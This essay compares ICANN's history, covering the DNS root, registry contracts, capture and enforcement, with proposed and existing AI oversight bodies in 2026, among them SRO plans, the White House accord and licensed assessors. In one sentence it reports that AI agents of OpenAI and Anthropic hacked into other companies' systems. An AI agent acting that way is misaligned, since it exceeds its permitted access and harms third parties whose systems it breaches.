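# What ICANN's record predicts for AI safety bodies run by industry and government

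## ICANN, the domain name system and the limits of one case

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, such as example.org. It was founded in 1998 and is incorporated in California. The US Commerce Department supervised it until 2016, and no government runs it today. Governments, engineers, ordinary users and companies that sell domain names take part in its decisions, and the resulting rules bind companies around the world through private contracts.

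ICANN has since become a reference point for people who want to oversee artificial intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI developer OpenAI, called it "another potential model" for global AI governance, alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency, in a Washington Post op-ed that Axios (2024) previewed. ICANN's board chair, Sinha (2024), wrote in a letter that AI governance falls outside ICANN's remit unless AI threatens the unity of the domain name space. ICANN is therefore relevant as an example of how a private body that includes both industry and government has worked over nearly three decades.

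### How a name is looked up

Computers on the internet find one another by numbers called IP addresses, but people prefer names. The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that turns names into numbers. It is distributed, so no single computer holds all of it. A name has levels, which run from right to left. In www.example.com, the top-level domain is .com, and "example" is a name inside it.

Conrad (2020), in *Brief Overview of the Root Server System*, follows that very name through a lookup, starting from the moment someone types it into a browser:

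1. The browser sends the name to a resolver, the software that does the searching.
2. If the resolver has no recent answer in its memory, it sends a query to a root server. Root servers hold only the root zone, the master list of top-level domains and of the servers responsible for each. The root server therefore returns a referral, a list of the servers for .com.
3. The resolver sends the same query to one of the .com servers, which returns a list of the servers for example.com.
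4. The resolver queries an example.com server. This one has the actual address, and returns it.
5. The resolver passes the number to the browser and keeps a copy, so that the next lookup can skip most of these steps.

ICANN's *Understanding the Internet's Root Server System* (2022) illustrates a domain name lookup with www.icann.org, which resolves to the IP address 192.0.43.7.

Twelve organisations, including ICANN, operate the root servers, which in 2020 comprised over 1,000 machines and handled more than 70 billion queries a day. ICANN is important because it manages the root zone, the list that all of those machines copy. This work is part of the IANA functions, the clerical upkeep of the root zone, the top-level pool of IP addresses and the numbers that internet protocols use.

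Registries and registrars are the two kinds of company that operate below the root. A registry runs a top-level domain and keeps the authoritative database of every name in it. A registrar sells names to the public. When someone wants to buy example.com, the registrar checks that the name is free and enters it with the registry. ICANN's rules apply mainly to generic top-level domains (gTLDs), such as .com and .org, rather than to country domains such as .fr.

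### Why someone has to decide what is on the list

In *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior internet engineers, explains why the master list needs a single keeper. If two rival organisations each published a root zone with its own version of .shop, a resolver could not detect the conflict or choose between the two. It would accept the first answer that arrived as valid, so two people with different internet providers could click on the same link and land on different sites.

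The memo describes a scheme in which the rivals divide the work, with one authority assigning names that have an odd number of characters and another assigning names that have an even number. Both would have to agree to that rule and keep to it, so there would still be a single set of rules. The engineers concluded that "There is no getting away from the unique root of the public DNS".

This is a strong argument for one list, but it doesn't settle who should write the list or which names belong on it. Engineering can't settle whether to add a new top-level domain, which applicant should run it or what happens when a name conflicts with a trademark, because these are questions about money and rights. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in the early disputes, told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, that highly skilled computer scientists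 had found themselves making policy about markets and trademarks. The fight that led to ICANN's creation began over whether to add new top-level domains, and it grew much larger because people saw the DNS as the one central point from which somebody might control the internet.

### The parts of ICANN

ICANN has a board, a staff and a "community", its word for everyone else who takes part. The board has sixteen voting members and four non-voting liaisons. According to BTW Media's *Sixteen Voting Directors and the Scale of Global Claims*, a nominating committee picks eight of the voters, bodies within the community pick seven, and ICANN's president holds the last seat. Directors must act in what they believe to be ICANN's best interests, and do not represent whoever chose them. The staff work under the president, managing the contracts and keeping the root zone up to date.

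Most of ICANN's rules start in community groups. In the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), registries, registrars, other businesses and non-commercial users write policy for gTLDs and send it to the board. Separate bodies deal with country domains and IP addresses. Governments advise the board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), and individual users have a fifteen-member advisory committee.

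ICANN binds companies through contracts, not a treaty. A registry or registrar of gTLDs signs an agreement with ICANN that also commits it to following certain policies made later through ICANN's process, known as consensus policies. CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root* describes the root as operating within private law, through contracts and policies that ICANN, the registry company Verisign and others administer. The board is subject to two checks. In an Independent Review Process, outside arbitrators can rule on whether ICANN broke its own bylaws. Since 2016, the community has also had its own legal body, the Empowered Community, which can reject budgets and bylaws or remove directors.

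The main dates, for which ICANNWiki and the Internet Governance Project, Mueller's research group, supply much of the early part:

- 1998: founding of ICANN
- 2002: reform process and rewritten bylaws
- 2005: UN summit agreement on a definition of internet governance
- 2012: first major application round for new gTLDs
- 2014: start of the transfer of supervision away from the US government
- May 2016: adoption of new bylaws
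- 2016: end of US supervision
- December 2025: UN General Assembly's reaffirmation of the 2005 definition
- August 2026: close of applications in the second major round
- November 2026: 1,610 applications under evaluation, by the count in CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*

### "Multistakeholder" and "capture"

A multistakeholder body is an organisation where companies, governments, technical experts and civil society (campaign groups, charities and other non-commercial bodies) all take part in decisions. It differs from a treaty organisation, where states decide, and from a trade association, where companies do. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN director, recounts in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* (2026) how the UN summit of 2005 included this approach in its definition of internet governance.

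Calling a body "multistakeholder" describes who takes part but reveals very little about how much say each participant has. At NETmundial, a 2014 conference in Brazil, speakers from governments, civil society and business queued in separate lines, which took turns as equals. At ICANN, governments mostly advise, while businesses vote in the body that writes the rules. A group can also have people taking part without being represented. CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* argues that the fifteen people on ICANN's users' committee can advise on what users need but cannot represent billions of them.

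A body is captured when its decisions consistently bend towards the interests of those it is meant to oversee, or of one powerful participant. A single decision that pleases the registries is weak evidence of capture, because it may also have been the right decision. People use the word "capture" for at least three different problems, which have different causes.

Industry can capture a body simply by taking part in it. Mueller told Hendrix that participation takes time and money, and that only specialists and businesses that profit from the outcome can keep it up. Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican academic and veteran of internet governance, described a longer process in a mailing-list discussion that Crépin-Leblond (2026) started. Using tobacco and the environment as the pattern, Pisanty said that rich companies first deny the problem, then deny responsibility for it, then accept the weakest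 regulation on offer for fear of something worse, and finally try to weaken and capture the regulator.

A government can capture a body like ICANN only if it has a power over it that other governments lack. The United States had such a power until 2016, and other governments objected to it for years. This power made capture possible, but showing that it happened would require identifying decisions that the United States distorted by using the power.

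Finally, insiders can run a body to protect the body itself. In Mueller's account of early ICANN, the legal department saw its mission as shielding the corporation from outside disruption, and it resisted having elected directors. When users elected several critics anyway, the rest of the board isolated them, and ICANN later abolished the elections. Mueller had campaigned for those elections and so is not a neutral witness, but the abolition is a matter of record.

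These problems are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can make another worse. According to Mueller, the US government kept its hold on ICANN partly because nobody trusted the people running it, so distrust of insiders prolonged a government's power. Deciding how many bodies to have raises a similar difficulty. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, argue that a single central institution can be easier to capture because lobbyists have only one target. They add that having many institutions may also favor the powerful, because only they can afford to send people to every meeting.

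### What one organisation's history can show

Most writing on AI governance draws on several precedents at once. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists civil aviation, climate science, particle physics, financial standards and arms control among the fields from which scholars have borrowed. Comparing cases makes patterns visible. Cihon and colleagues, for example, note that 19 countries needed 8 months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs in the 1947 round of trade talks, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. Although such surveys show that large negotiations tend to be slow, they give each case only a sentence or two, which is too little to explain what slowed it.

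A single case studied in depth can show, step by step, how a mechanism fails: who had the power to delay, what they gained, which safeguard existed on paper and why nobody could use it. It can also show how long repairs take. According to the Internet Governance Project's summary of Mueller's book, ICANN struggled with organisational and accountability problems for its first 15 years. The bylaws that overhauled its accountability came in 2016, 18 years after it was founded. This suggests that if a similar body leaves its accountability to be fixed later, the repair could take many years.

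One case cannot give a failure rate. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all bodies like ICANN fail in some particular way, and that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is considered equally likely beforehand. After seeing one body fail, the probability density for $p$ becomes $2p$, and its central 95% runs from about 0.16 to about 0.99, so the failure might be occasional or nearly certain. Even this calculation overstates what the case can show, because it treats ICANN as a random draw. People discuss ICANN because it survived and became important, and historians write less about bodies that collapsed early.

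Repeated events within ICANN provide some evidence, but less than their number suggests. In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (CircleID, 2026), Sophia Bekele, who fought ICANN over the .africa domain, counts more than a dozen arbitration cases since the 2012 round. Those cases all arose in one organisation with one legal tradition, so they are far from a dozen independent trials. Comparing ICANN before and after 2016 is also difficult, because the US government gave up its supervision and ICANN got new bylaws that year, and either could have caused later changes.

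Then there is the distance between domain names and AI. Four differences matter most:

- ICANN's field has a single control point in the root zone, and AI, as Pisanty observed, so far has none.
- The stakes are lower, since engineers could run the DNS from day to day without high risks, in Kleinwächter's judgement, while AI may produce systems that escape human control.
- The technology is slower, for the basic DNS standards date from 1987, whereas the leading AI models change within months.
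- Secrecy plays little part in domain names, while AI developers keep model weights and many test results to themselves.

Low stakes, slow technology and open records should all have made ICANN's work easier. Its failures are therefore better evidence about AI bodies than its successes, which may be due to these easier conditions. If ICANN still needed years to repair some part of itself, there is no obvious reason to expect an AI body built the same way to be quicker. But higher stakes also bring attention and money, which weakens this inference. A serious AI accident might force through in weeks the kind of reform that took ICANN more than a decade.

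Charles Mok, a Stanford research scholar who once chaired ICANN's organisation for users in the Asia-Pacific region, goes further and rejects ICANN as a model for AI altogether, though others cite him for the opposite view. In *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (CircleID, 2026), he argued that ICANN came about because the internet was just turning commercial, the US government wanted to hand over its administration, and a generation of engineers was willing to build the institutions. Domain names also had to be unique, and the fees on them gave ICANN a steady income. People wanted a single internet then, but hardly anyone now wants a single AI, and most governments would like more suppliers to choose from.

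Bekele's reply nonetheless treated Mok as a supporter of the ICANN model. Mok answered in a comment on 7 March 2026 that "ICANN cannot be a model for AI governance" and that the article had argued the same. Bekele then quoted a July 2024 LinkedIn post as Mok's earlier opinion, but the post's "potential model" sentence comes from Altman's op-ed of that month.

In the article, Mok still thinks AI governance can learn from the internet's experience, even though the analogy is imperfect. Mok would carry over the sharing of power among many groups, which AI governance lacks. *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (Mok, 2026), a note on a panel discussion in Taipei that May, suggests more modestly that there may be room for "regulations with multistakeholder characteristics", meaning government rules that companies, engineers and civil society take a larger part in making.

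## The AI oversight bodies proposed or at work in 2026

AI has no equivalent of ICANN. As of December 2026, the United States has a set of voluntary pledges by developers, a White House task force that follows up on them, and several proposals for stronger oversight. Most of the proposals follow one of two designs, neither of which exists at the federal level. In a self-regulatory organization (SRO), developers write binding rules for their own industry and a government agency supervises them. In a licensed-assessor system, the government authorizes private firms to check developers' safety practices.

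### Early access and the June executive order

The US government already sees some models before the public does. According to the accounting firm EY, the Trump administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, early access to models.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which made early government access a general policy. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to work out the details. According to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), agencies must build a classified set of benchmarks for a model's hacking ability and choose the score at which a model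 becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The test is about cyber capability, so a model dangerous only in biology would not obviously trigger it. Outsiders will also find it hard to check decisions that rest on secret benchmarks.

The order is far from compulsory. EY notes that the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies raised concerns about innovation. That draft had a much longer review window, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). By early July, officials were negotiating with developers to settle benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad.

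Meanwhile, the government was pressing companies case by case. In June it used export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies called these moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Their complaints help explain why the idea of a permanent regulator suddenly gained support in the industry.

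### Plans for a self-regulatory organization

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The most detailed plan for an AI SRO is in articles by Mark Thomas, a recent Harvard law graduate. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists an SRO's key features: mandatory membership, industry funding, and a supervisor that can direct or veto what the body does. It also explains that the rules bind members with the force of law.

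In a self-regulatory organization (SRO), the industry drafts the rules and the government makes the final decision on them. Like an SRO, ICANN is private, but it relies on contracts and no longer has a supervisor.

Thomas made the case for an AI version in April 2026, mainly on the grounds of competition. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Each company therefore has a reason to spend less time on safety, even if all would prefer a slower pace. Anthropic gave roughly this explanation when it dropped a safety guarantee for new models. If every developer has to join the same body and follow the same rules, a cautious developer no longer falls behind the others. A statute could also exempt their cooperation from antitrust law, which otherwise makes it risky for rivals to agree on how to behave.

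The body would deal only with catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems acting on their own. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, illustrates how it would work with a model that does too well on a test of biological risk:

1. The model scores above a threshold that the SRO has set.
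2. The developer must run a further set of safety tests and submit the results before release.
3. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to reduce the risk or keep the model off the market.
4. If the developer releases the model without finishing this process, the SRO can suspend it and impose fines.
5. If the SRO does nothing, the supervising agency could go to court itself, provided that Congress has given it the power to do so.

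By July the plan specified that membership would cover anyone maintaining a model trained with at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market had reached. The supervisor would update this threshold instead of the SRO, because existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favor. Developers would have to run safety evaluations even on models used only internally. Thomas, who had first wanted a new supervising agency, now proposed to build one around CAISI.

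The argument from competition works best for companies that US law can reach. Thomas would keep foreign developers out of the SRO and instead forbid American cloud hosts and resellers to offer foreign models without certification. This would control business use more reliably than individual use, since a determined person can get around a block. Members of a strict SRO would therefore still face some uncertified competition, though probably much less than they do now.

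Companies and officials took up the FINRA comparison within months. Three leading developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, released their own plans in June for how the federal government should oversee AI. Google's plan included an SRO called "FARO", which would also cover foreign models. In the long run, countries would test their own companies' models and recognise one another's approvals. OpenAI pointed to CAISI as the body that already has the government's expertise.

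Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed in July with a personal essay proposing a standards body. Independent technical experts would review models under federal oversight, using tests developed with government agencies and the national laboratories. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the plan. Thomas reports that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, but by early December nobody had set one up.

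Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to draft a government version. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had the draft in July, and Trump had not yet reviewed it. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, banks worried about cyberattacks would join AI companies in setting the standards. Nobody had settled which tests the regulator would use. Accounts differ on who would supervise it. Bloomberg's sources named the SEC, but in September the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) wrote that it would report to a Treasury official, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. The difference could be due to changes in the draft over the summer.

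The plan came closest to official action in a draft executive order calling for an SRO for the developers of the most advanced models. Officials circulated the draft inside the administration, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Thomas thinks a president could sponsor a voluntary forerunner under the Defense Production Act and make federal contracts depend on following its standards, but only Congress could make membership compulsory.

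### The White House accord and what followed

On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis took the post as a fair warning about every proposal for a federal regulator. Gadinis reads the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as putting every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under White House control. That would include the office Senator John Thune wants, which could block a model's release, and the cabinet agency Senator Bernie Sanders wants in place before AI development continues. Thomas accepts the legal point but concludes that, because no agency can now be independent, the independence has to come from the private body beneath it.

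On 29 September, two weeks after the post, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a set of voluntary pledges called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The six companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls against unintended hacking. Independent auditors would assess the models, and a committee of each company's board would review progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump comparing the document to a constitution.

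The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the announcement did not specify any. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On the same day, he signed a separate executive order that deals only with terminology, telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*).

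On 4 October Trump created the next body, the Super Intelligence Force, whose name comes from that vocabulary. It is a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leading members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and Wiles. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Despite this wide consultation, it is not a multistakeholder body, because the members Trump named are all officials. The announcement did not make clear whether the task force replaces the ten-person board.

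The task force's main result so far is a timetable, accepted by the six companies (with xAI now listed under SpaceX) in early December, for promises that previously had no dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

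The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. Each company also sets its own standards, so six auditors could check six different things. The accord therefore falls short of an SRO, which would need compulsory membership, common rules and an agency able to overrule the industry. It could still become the basis of one if the companies' standards converge and Congress or an agency later makes them binding.

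### Licensed assessors

The alternative design relies less on a single industry body. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private assessor that the government authorises to check an AI developer's safety practices. Auditors under the White House accord don't have this authorisation; the company hires them.

The policy analyst Dean Ball set out an influential version in a 2025 paper on the private governance of frontier AI. Developers could choose to submit to a government-certified private body, and those that did would gain protection from some lawsuits over the misuse of their models. Thomas notes that if one member's safety failure leads the government to decertify the body, all its members lose their legal protection, so each has a reason to join a strict body with careful members. Thomas objects that this pressure is weaker in a body with few members, and the model allows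 for small, specialised bodies.

A related proposal, "regulatory markets", would bar developers from deploying a model without an auditor's approval. A government-organised expert group would set the required outcomes and license the auditors. Thomas objects that the group could judge the auditors' work only by running its own tests, which would duplicate theirs. The objection has some force, though spot checks might cost much less than a complete second review.

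California has gone furthest in this direction, but the legal position is confusing. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. A separate bill, SB 813, would create a state commission to license IVOs, which could then give legal benefits to the companies they verify. Participation would be voluntary, and the bill was still pending in April. In mid-September Gadinis wrote that California had "registered the inspectors last week", but it is unclear under which statute. SB 813 is the obvious candidate because it covers the same subject, but that does not establish that it had become law. Without knowing the statute, it is impossible to say whether developers have to use the registered assessors.

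The text of the FRONTIER Act appeared in July 2026 and brought licensed assessors into the federal debate. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. It also relies on outside evaluators but would not require them to be licensed, so it belongs only loosely with the IVO designs. Under this bill, the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could stop a model. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage overriding some state laws. Neither bill has become law. Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse over AI at the end of September, and Trump opposed federal legislation.

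All these designs need a standard for assessors to apply. Gadinis proposes a written one for frontier developers, modelled on accounting, with auditors to verify that each company has followed it. The accounting profession founded an international standards committee in 1973. The committee remained a club until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed, and it didn't separate its rule-writers from the industry that paid for them until 2001. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the resulting standards. Gadinis presents this as a success, and it is one, but the reform took 28 years and needed an outside agency that could withhold recognition. ICANN took 18 years to overhaul its accountability. These are only two cases, but both suggest that it is risky to start with a club and plan to fix it later.

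### Industry forums and international bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. The forum coordinates its members' work on managing risk. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO" and originally wanted a supervising agency to recognise it as the official rule-writer. The forum has no statutory authority and cannot compel anyone to join.

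Some of the same companies have also made promises in Britain. King Charles III invited interested parties to Dumfries House in Scotland, and after two months of negotiation, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten principles for responsible development. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts discussions on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Dumfries House Principles are pledges that are not backed by any body that could make rules.

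On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made the more ambitious proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but warned that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. The two companies have discussed a possible rule, but their exchange has not produced an institution to set or check the limits.

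The European Commission published the code of practice on general-purpose AI in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and around a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments contributed. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. This drafting process resembles ICANN's policymaking more than any other process covered here. The resemblance ends when the text is finished, because EU officials enforce the Act and the participants have no continuing vote.

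The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses evidence about AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other groups, with its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can impose binding rules on AI developers. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November, governments agreed that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is close to the usual argument for multistakeholder governance, but the declaration is a diplomatic statement.

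The table below runs from the arrangements closest to binding law to those that only advise. The multistakeholder ones are European or global, while the main American plans are for industry bodies under a supervisor. ICANN's experience with companies and a supervising government is therefore most relevant to the American plans, and its experience with mixed participation is most relevant to the multistakeholder ones.

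| Body or plan | Legal force in December 2026 | Who takes part | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, but a route to complying with binding law | Independent experts, companies, academics, civil society, governments | Multistakeholder, in the drafting |
| California's registered assessors | Registration reported; statute unclear | State government, private assessors | Licensed assessors |
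| SRO plans of Thomas and Google | None; binding if Congress enacted them | Developers, a supervising agency | Industry body under a supervisor |
| Bessent plan and draft executive order | None; order stalled in August | AI companies, banks (in the Bessent plan), a federal supervisor | Industry body under a supervisor |
| Hassabis's standards body | None; voluntary at first if created | Technical experts, developers, federal government | Industry-funded body under a supervisor |
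| FRONTIER Act | None; not enacted | Federal government, licensed assessors, developers | Licensed assessors |
| Anthropic's bill | None; not enacted | Federal government, unlicensed evaluators, developers | Outside evaluation |
| June executive order and CAISI agreements | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | Federal government, developers | Government testing by agreement |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines | Six companies, the White House task force | Industry pledge |
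| Frontier Model Forum | None | Developers | Industry body without a supervisor |
| Dumfries House Principles | Voluntary | Developers, a non-profit drafter | Industry pledge |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange on limits | None; a proposal and a reply | Two developers | Discussion between companies |
| UN scientific panel | Advisory | Experts | Expert body |
| UN Global Dialogue | Advisory | Governments and other groups | Multistakeholder discussion |

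## Why companies obey: the root, contracts and what AI has instead

Few of the AI bodies planned or operating in 2026 could make a developer do anything it had not agreed to. ICANN has no statutory power to fine anyone either, but companies all over the world follow its rules because they each need an entry in the root zone, which ICANN controls.

### From the root to the customer

Suppose that a company wants to run a new generic top-level domain.

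1. It needs an entry in the root zone. Without one, root servers have nowhere to refer queries for names in the new domain, and those names don't work for ordinary users. ICANN decides what the root zone contains. According to Kane, in *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement*, Verisign then makes the change, runs some checks and publishes the new file to the organisations that operate the root servers.
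2. To get the entry, the company signs a contract. Under ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026), the standard form that ICANN's board approved on 12 March 2026, it becomes the domain's operator for ten years and can normally expect renewal.
3. The contract binds the company to consensus policies, including ones that nobody has written yet. Future policies must follow ICANN's procedure and stay within a list of permitted topics.
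4. With few exceptions, the company may sell names only through registrars that ICANN has accredited, and it must not discriminate between them.
5. Registrars have to sign a contract of their own, ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023), which sets minimum standards and also ties them to consensus policies. A registrar that loses its accreditation loses nearly all its business in gTLDs.

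The conditions also apply to ordinary customers, most of whom never deal with ICANN. *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace*, a 2000 law article by Froomkin, describes two early ones. Anyone registering a name had to publish an address and telephone number, and had to accept arbitration if a trademark owner objected. According to Froomkin, whoever can create a domain can also destroy it, and can therefore attach conditions to its use.

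Few companies would willingly agree to follow rules that haven't been written yet. Registries do it because otherwise they would have no domain to sell. An AI body that asks developers for the same open-ended commitment should expect them to refuse unless refusing would shut them out of a market. The White House accord fits this prediction, since a company loses little by leaving it and each signatory sets its own standards. But the accord is only two months old, so this is weak evidence. If members of a voluntary AI body obeyed a costly rule they had opposed, that would count against the prediction.

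### What happens to a company that refuses

A company that refuses to sign ICANN's contract never enters the root. If it signs and later breaks the rules, ICANN sends a notice and the company has 30 days to fix the breach. If it doesn't, ICANN can end the contract with at least 30 more days' notice, so an uncontested case could cost the company its domain in about two months. The company can instead demand mediation and then binding arbitration, in which ICANN has to prove its case. ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026), a marked-up copy of the contract, shows that the latest revision shortened mediation from 90 days to 60. When the contract ends, the company loses its right to run the domain, and ICANN can choose a successor.

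Atgron, the small American company that ran the .wed registry, did fight ICANN. According to Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures*, it sold wedding domains for about $50 a year and planned to charge $30,000 for renewal after the second year, so that couples would give up names that others might want. Only one registrar agreed to sell the domains, and the registry had 39 names. According to its termination letter (ICANN, 2020), ICANN sent Atgron a breach notice on 7 December 2017, and an arbitrator found on 16 September 2020 that Atgron had not paid its fees. ICANN ended the contract on 5 October 2020, 1,033 days after the breach notice.

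Those 39 names kept working because ICANN had brought in Nominet, the registry for .uk, to run .wed as an emergency operator. ICANN is more willing to delete a domain that has no outside customers. When a company's private brand domain shuts down, for example, ICANN removes it from the root.

ICANN's power to cut a company off is therefore real, but using it can hurt people who have done nothing wrong, especially when the registry is large. Deleting .com would break well over a hundred million names, so it is hardly a believable threat against Verisign, which runs .com.

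An AI body that can only withdraw permission to deploy should expect the same difficulty with a model that hospitals and banks have built into their systems. Arranging an emergency operator would also be harder, because nobody else can run a developer's model without its weights, the numbers that training produces. But customers could often switch to a rival model. ICANN's record moderately supports this prediction, since the reason for its caution isn't specific to domain names. The main evidence against it is the June export controls, which forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model. Thomas notes that officials had lifted the controls by the end of July, after informal negotiations.

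### Where ICANN's leverage runs out

Country domains are largely outside these contracts. Many were in the root before ICANN existed, so ICANN had little to offer their managers in return for signing. Some managers have signed short agreements or exchanged letters with ICANN, and others have signed nothing. Their payments to ICANN are voluntary. Deleting a country's domain would also cut off everyone who uses it. When Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's .ru after the invasion of 2022, ICANN refused, partly because its policies gave it no power to disconnect a country's domain unilaterally.

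This suggests that a new AI body will find it easier to bind newcomers than developers with products already on the market. But the evidence is mixed. Country domains have governments behind them, which AI companies may not. Network Solutions, which ran .com before ICANN existed, accepted ICANN's authority, but the Commerce Department helped negotiate the agreements and had its own contract with the company. An AI body will probably need similar help from a government to bind the leading developers.

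A company that ICANN turns away can join an alternative root, a rival list of top-level domains. New.net tried this in 2001, selling names in 20 domains of its own, including .shop. It persuaded several internet providers to recognise them, but customers of other providers had to install extra software, so the owner of a New.net name could never be sure that a customer could find the website or that an email would arrive. The business faded, and ICANN later gave .shop to a different company. ICANN did not need to forbid alternative roots, because people want one shared name space and almost everyone already uses the official root.

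This preference protects the shared list, but not necessarily whoever controls it. Jon Postel showed this in January 1998, months before ICANN was founded. He was a computer scientist who had kept the internet's lists of names and numbers for many years under US government contracts. The root servers then copied their data from a machine at Network Solutions. Postel emailed the operators of eight of them and asked them to copy it from a computer he controlled instead, and they did. Both computers had the same file, so users noticed nothing, but Postel could now add new domains without the company's agreement. Senior US officials demanded that he reverse the change, and he did so within days, calling it a test. Froomkin records that the government also amended its contract with Network Solutions to make clear that the government had final authority.

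Postel had no legal power over the eight operators, who cooperated because they trusted him. The incident is good evidence that control of the root depended on cooperation, though it would have been a harder test if Postel had sent out a different list. It also shows that a government could restore its control by pressuring one person.

The root servers still depend on cooperation. APNIC's *Governance of the DNS root zone* (2025) describes their operators as independent bodies that promise to publish the root zone faithfully. When someone on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers (2021) assumed that the IANA staff could compel an operator to follow policy, David Conrad replied, "Not in the slightest." The operators' advisory committee proposed a formal governance model in 2018, and Verd (2026) reports that a working group agreed on one in February 2026.

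### Mueller's argument about leverage

Milton Mueller used the root to argue against global AI governance in a June 2024 keynote (Internet Governance Project, 2024). He asked of the UN, the OECD and others who call for it, "What is their point of leverage for governance?" AI has no root zone, so a global body has no list from which it could remove a developer.

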